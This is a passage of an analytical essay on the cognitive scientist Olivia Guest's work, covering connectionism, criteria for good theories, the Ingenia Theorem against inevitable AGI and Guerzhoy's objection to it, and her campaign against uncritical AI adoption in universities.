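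The reply therefore answers the charge of faulty logic but does not solve the problem of multiple realisability. More matches of the same kind add little if networks with other mechanisms also achieve them. Modellers need tests on which the rival mechanisms would behave differently. Adversarial images are one such test, but researchers disagree about the results. Some take the errors as a sign that networks differ greatly from people, while others find something human-like in them. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science* (2024), a survey of deep networks in the field, treats the comparison of humans and machines as an ongoing methodological problem. Guest's earlier work with Love had claimed only that deep networks were consistent with the success of brain imaging, which is about as much as a match alone can establish.

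### Connectionism, cakes and porcelain

Guest and Martin took the analysis further in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism* (2025), published in *Psychological Review*. They distinguish two tendencies in connectionism that differ in their goals, mechanisms and scientific questions. The hub-and-spoke model belongs to the classical one, while modern connectionists rely on deep networks. (Philosophers also use "classical" for connectionism's rival, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* does when it contrasts neural networks with "the classical theory of the mind".)

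Rogers and colleagues built the hub, a claim about the brain, into their network and then damaged the network to test that claim. In contrast, engineers designed many deep networks to label photographs, and neuroscientists later compared them with brains. A good match between such a network and the brain is harder to interpret because nobody had proposed the network's structure as a theory of the brain.

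Guest and Martin argue that connectionists often don't follow their own arguments to their conclusions, and that closer attention to theory could prevent the cycle of "AI summers" and "AI winters", in which enthusiasm for AI rises and collapses. That seems optimistic, since the cycle also depends on investors and the price of computing.

In *Are Neurocognitive Representations 'Small Cakes'?*, Guest and Martin (2025) criticise theories that place a meaningful representation in the brain without explaining who reads it. One example is the cognitive map, which is supposed to help people navigate and remember events. A map is useful only to someone who can read it. If the reader is another part of the brain, the theory has to explain how that part understands the map, and the same problem recurs without end. They argue that, in practice, scientists supply the missing understanding themselves.

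*Modern Alchemy* (2025), by Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, questions whether cognitive scientists can reverse-engineer the mind. Europeans spent centuries trying to copy Chinese porcelain before the alchemist Johann Böttger produced true porcelain in Saxony in 1708. The copy had to share the original's properties, such as whiteness and translucency. When the Soviet Union and its allies copied IBM's System/360 computer, the copy had to perform the same computations, which many different machines could have done. Guest and her co-authors argue that researchers who correlate networks with brains treat the mind like porcelain while calling it a computer. Both groups of engineers also relied on industrial espionage, which neuroscientists cannot use. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued in 1995 that reverse engineering was the right way to do cognitive science, and that building a working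 system could prove that one understood the human mechanism.

### What makes a theory good

If a close fit with data is not enough, scientists need other grounds for preferring one theory to another. In *What Makes a Good Theory*, Guest (2024) compares judging theories by fit alone to judging houses by their number of bricks, which would rank a large enough pile of bricks above a house.

She proposes four broad categories. The first, metaphysical commitment, covers what a theory takes for granted. A theory of memory, for example, assumes that memory exists. Discursive survival depends on whether interested outsiders can understand the theory and whether it withstands their criticism. Guest objects to theories so vague that their supporters can change them without anyone noticing. Empirical interface concerns how observations would strengthen, weaken or change the theory. A theory not yet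 ready for testing can still be good if its supporters are open about that.

The last category, minimising harm, differs most from the usual theoretical virtues, such as accuracy and simplicity. Guest includes harm to society, as when eugenics gave scientific prestige to forced sterilisation, and harm within science. One of her examples of the latter is Margaret Masterman, a pioneer of machine translation whose ideas became common in AI after others rediscovered them or wrote them up without crediting her.

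Guest wants scientists to write down, in words, diagrams or formulas, how they apply such criteria, and calls the result a metatheoretical calculus. In her version, θ stands for a single theory, which may be one article, and arrows connect it to the theories that descend from it. If a theory has a vice, all its descendants have it too.

That rule is too strong. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, two of the founders of modern statistics, were eugenicists, and their history is a good reason to examine how people use statistics, but it doesn't make every later statistical theory harmful. The rule also conflicts with Guest's advice to improve a theory by removing its vices, because no revised version could be free of them. She does not insist on her version and invites scientists to construct their own.

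This freedom makes it harder to settle disputes between scientists who have chosen different criteria. Levenstein, De Santo and colleagues (2024) offer a more unified standard in *The Problem-Ladenness of Theory*, treating theoretical virtues as rules of thumb for estimating how much a theory contributes to its field's knowledge. Guest's criteria require more than that, since a theory could add to knowledge and still do harm.

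## Criticism of AI with Iris van Rooij

At Radboud, Guest became a colleague of Iris van Rooij, a professor of computational cognitive science in the same department. Van Rooij studies how much computation different theories of the mind require, and argued in 2008 that a theory is plausible only if a brain could carry out its computations in a realistic time. Guest had been asking what people can learn about the mind from a network that performs well.

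Van Rooij, Guest and four co-authors applied both interests to the claims of AI companies in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They set out to refute the idea that machine learning will inevitably and soon produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system with human-like or human-level cognition.

### An engineer with perfect data

Their argument begins with a fictional engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build such a system by training it on examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Ingenia can draw as many examples as time allows from a distribution, D, which captures how people behave. Ingenia must then find a program that behaves roughly as people do.

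To make this precise, van Rooij and her co-authors encode each situation *s* as a string of *n* zeros and ones. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ contains those that a person might show in situation *s*. Ingenia needs a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n).

The fraction is the success rate of blind guessing, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat it. The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten of them suit each situation, so that guessing works 1% of the time. If situations are 100 digits long and the margin is 1/n², a program that is right 1.01% of the time is good enough. Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as its chance of finding one is not negligible.

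The other conditions are just as generous. The data contain no errors or bias, and Ingenia may use any learning method, even one not yet invented. Van Rooij and her co-authors also grant that thinking is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists, and that this program fits within the limit *K*. They require only that Ingenia's programming language can express simple things such as feedforward networks (networks without loops) or logic circuits.

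They then prove that the problem is intractable. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. When *n* is 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. At a billion steps a second, a computer would need about 40 trillion years to finish the second.

### The proof

The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection to the mind. The input is a set of digit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

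Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance by treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. They would run the method several times, test each resulting program on fresh examples and keep the best. If the best program clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect program must exist. If it didn't, there is almost certainly no perfect program. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara had ruled out, so Ingenia's method cannot exist.

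Like most results of this kind, the proof depends on the widely held but unproven assumption that the hardest problems in a class called NP have no fast solution. Van Rooij and her co-authors call their result the Ingenia Theorem. They conclude that nobody can claim AGI is inevitable, because that would require a feasible procedure for finding it.

### Guerzhoy's objection

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues that the symbol D changes meaning between the thought experiment and the proof (*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, 2024). In the thought experiment, D stands for human behaviour, but in the proof it stands for any distribution that a fast program can generate. A method that fails on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance might therefore still learn human behaviour.

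To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces "AGI" with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics does not change, so the proof would imply that this task is intractable too, yet a neural network learned it in 2012. The same substitution works for the trivial task of telling dark images from bright ones.

Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can exploit. Chess players, for instance, nearly always make legal moves. Engineers also build assumptions into their methods, for example by designing a network to suit natural images. A proof about AGI would first need a mathematical definition of "human-like", and would then have to show that no such assumptions suit human behaviour.

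Van Rooij had stressed on social media that the proof allows only distributions that a fast program can sample from. Guerzhoy replies that this still includes vast numbers of distributions that have nothing to do with people, such as the outputs of a cryptographic hash function. One could defend the proof by noting that people can compute such functions with pen and paper. But if the data include the steps of their calculations, learning may become much easier. Failure to learn is unsurprising if the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, and it then reveals little about intelligence.

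The objection succeeds. Van Rooij and her co-authors present the theorem as a lower bound because they consider Ingenia's task easier than the one real engineers face. It is easier in most respects but harder in one, because the method has to work on data that no human would produce. The theorem is therefore about learning in general and does not settle whether human behaviour is learnable. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that it is, and he agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

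Guerzhoy's paper appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the theorem. That year, van Rooij and Guest's preprint *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* again presented the theorem as established and did not mention the objection.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) added an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either something exponentially unlikely happened or the usual assumption about NP is false. This argument is less convincing than his first because intractability concerns how the computation needed to solve a whole family of problems grows with their size, while evolution had to solve only one case, over billions of years and without a dataset of human behaviour.

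### Makeism

The second half of *Reclaiming AI* depends less on the theorem. Van Rooij and her co-authors reject what they call makeism, the belief that building a mind is enough to explain it. In their 2026 article, van Rooij and Guest compare AI models with tide tables, which sailors used to predict high water long before anyone could explain it by the moon's gravity. A program might predict what people do just as well without explaining why they do it. Guest and Martin's point that different mechanisms can produce the same output leads to a similar conclusion.

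They still want cognitive scientists to use computers, but as aids to reasoning about theories. Their examples of good practice include Guest's simulations of brain damage and her work with Love on neural codes. Both used a program to test whether a claim could be true, without treating the program as a mind.

### The forecasts and the record of 2026

Van Rooij, Guest and their co-authors also made predictions that would not follow even if their proof were flawless. The theorem describes what happens as situations grow without limit, but it does not specify how long a situation must be before learning becomes infeasible, so it cannot yield a date. Yet they wrote that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, or even like a coherent part of one. In 2026 van Rooij and Guest wrote that the sun would die before anyone created AGI.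 They call today's systems "decoys" that seem human until someone tests them carefully.

These predictions are hard to refute because, according to the 2024 paper, anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. Careful tests have often exposed differences that casual ones missed, but under this rule, even if a system passed every test so far, that would only mean the tests were too easy.

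In 2025, Guest and her colleagues made the more testable claim that AI "is not able to produce actual, qualitative academic work." Guest repeats this on her page *Critical AI* on olivia.science.

Results from 2026 contradict this. In July, *Fortune* (2026) reported that AI had settled the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about when polynomial functions can be reversed. Carolyn Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* described how 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI systems' answers to ten difficult problems. Across four systems, seven of the ten problems received a passing answer. Researchers using Google's Gemini models have also solved open problems and refuted conjectures in theoretical computer science, economics, optimisation and physics.

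Mathematicians count a correct proof of an open problem as academic work, whether or not it comes with a good explanation. One could reply that academic work also means understanding. The mathematician Akhil Mathew, who suggested the Jacobian problem, told *Fortune* that AI gives mathematicians the "how" without the "why", which is a real shortcoming.

The results also count against the 2024 paper's warning that performance cannot scale up, if the warning refers to useful work. But they come mostly from mathematics and related fields, so they do not show human-level ability in all fields.

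None of this affects the theorem, which is a mathematical result about a different task. It also doesn't show that AI systems think as people do. A program that proves what no human could prove may even be rather unlike a human. The forecast about the next few decades remains open, though the theorem gives little reason to believe it.

Van Rooij and Guest also argue that nobody can automate cognitive science, partly because finding theories that explain behaviour is itself intractable. They accept that human scientists face the same limit and make progress by proposing and analysing theories, which are often wrong. If people can make progress this way, intractability alone does not show that machines cannot.

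### The campaign in universities

Guest and van Rooij were the first two names on *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia*, an open letter to Dutch universities dated 27 June 2025. They and their colleagues made five demands of universities: keep AI out of their software, ban its use in student assignments, stop normalising AI hype, protect the freedom of staff to enforce these rules, and support critical discussion of AI without industry funding. They also asked universities to reconsider financial ties with AI companies.

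The first signatories included a microbiologist, a professor of literature and Ronald de Haan, a co-author of the theorem. Van Rooij (2025) wrote in *Waardengedreven AI* ("value-driven AI") that more than 1,200 people had signed by 28 September. Van Rooij also accused the association of Dutch universities and two trade unions of pushing AI into academic systems without the consent of staff and students.

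Guest and 17 co-authors set out the case at length in *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, a September 2025 preprint that the journal *Digital Culture & Education* published in 2026. Guest also made posters with the question *Have you considered NOT using AI?* and a code linking to the paper.

The campaign is part of a project on what Guest and her colleagues call critical AI literacy, the knowledge needed to tell hype from sound claims about computers. They think students of AI need a grounding in both computer science and cognitive science, free from industry influence. They also want universities to take back control of their own technology. Van Rooij helped organise a symposium on the subject in 2025.

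A critic on the blog Replication Index objected that the position paper treats all use of AI as uncritical. *Against the "Against"* (2025), which the critic wrote with ChatGPT, argues for adopting AI because, used properly, it can speed up learning, make education fairer and sharpen critical thinking. Guest and her colleagues report a cruder argument for adoption, that AI is inevitable and universities must adapt or be left behind. They are right to reject it, since a university can decide what software it buys and what it allows in an exam. But the theorem does not support their case against adoption, because a chatbot can be useful to a student without being human-like.

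The same critic objected to *Critical Artificial Intelligence Literacy for Psychologists* (2025), in which Guest and van Rooij warn against using AI to replace experimental participants or to do a psychologist's programming, writing and theorising. The critic's *Is Using AI in Science Really "Research Misconduct"?* (2025) challenges their statement that "contemporary AI is research misconduct." Passing off a chatbot's answers as data from people is misconduct, but the statement is hard to defend as a general rule, because a researcher who discloses the use of AI and publishes a proof that others can check has deceived nobody.

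### Do students lose their skills?

The open letter says that AI use "has been shown to hinder learning and deskill critical thought", but cites no particular study alongside the claim. The reading list at the end includes Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of automation* (1983), which describes how operators of automated industrial plants lose manual skills they no longer practise. This loss of skill makes the worry about students plausible, but it is not evidence about chatbots.

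The letter's case is strongest for written assignments. Students who hand in chatbot-written essays miss the practice the assignment was meant to give them, so a ban on that use is reasonable. The same reasoning does not cover a student who asks a chatbot to explain a method and then solves the exercises alone. Enthusiasts who expect AI to speed up learning need evidence too, ideally from comparisons of similar students who do and do not use it.

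### The comparison with tobacco

The signatories compare AI companies with the tobacco and petroleum industries, which sold harmful products and interfered with research on them. In *We've been here before!*, Guest (2026) develops the comparison. In the 1990s, Philip Morris ran a ten-year campaign for "sound science" to cast doubt on evidence that environmental toxins cause disease. Tobacco companies have since invested in medicine, including treatments for conditions that smoking causes. In 2021, Philip Morris International bought a firm that makes an inhaler for lung patients. Guest argues that technology companies likewise fund researchers and institutes, and that the resulting conflicts of interest often go unacknowledged.

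The comparison with tobacco is strongest on funding, where universities could act at once by publishing their contracts and refusing money that comes with conditions. Guest also suspects that AI companies are knowingly misleading the public. Researchers know about Philip Morris's motives from internal documents that came out in lawsuits, but AI companies' funding of academics does not prove a similar deception. The products also differ, since smoking has no safe and useful form, while a student can use AI either to avoid practice or to get more of it.

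The letter lists harms to learning, privacy, democracy and the environment. Neither it nor van Rooij and Guest's 2026 article mentions human extinction. Guest's page on olivia.science comes closest when it attributes the goal of human-like AI to "circular reasoning and anthropomorphism", but that is a judgement about AGI, not existential risk. A system could be dangerous without resembling a human mind, so even a valid proof that human-like AI is out of reach would not settle whether AI threatens humanity.

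### Gender, race and human-centred AI

Guest has also written about the people whom computing harms and whose work it hides. In *Towards decolonising computational sciences* (2021), Abeba Birhane and Guest argue that fields such as data science and cognitive science have inherited practices hostile to women of colour, and that focusing on individuals will not fix a systemic problem. In *Pygmalion Displacement* (2023), Erscoi, Kleinherenbrink and Guest argue that people who humanise machines often give them roles associated with women, and dehumanise women in the process. The title refers to the mythical sculptor who disliked real women and made a statue instead.

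In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2026), Guest defines AI as a relationship in which a device appears to do people's mental work, so even an abacus or an alarm clock qualifies. Such a device may enhance a human skill, replace it harmlessly or displace it in a way that harms people. Guest doubts that "human-centred" identifies a special kind of AI, because human thought is always involved. On her page about tobacco, she cites Valentina Ponomareva's 1998 warning that cosmonauts who only monitor automatic controls lose the skill to take over when the equipment fails. Guest's definition directs attention to the people around a machine, but it is so broad that it does little to distinguish an alarm clock from a program that can prove theorems.
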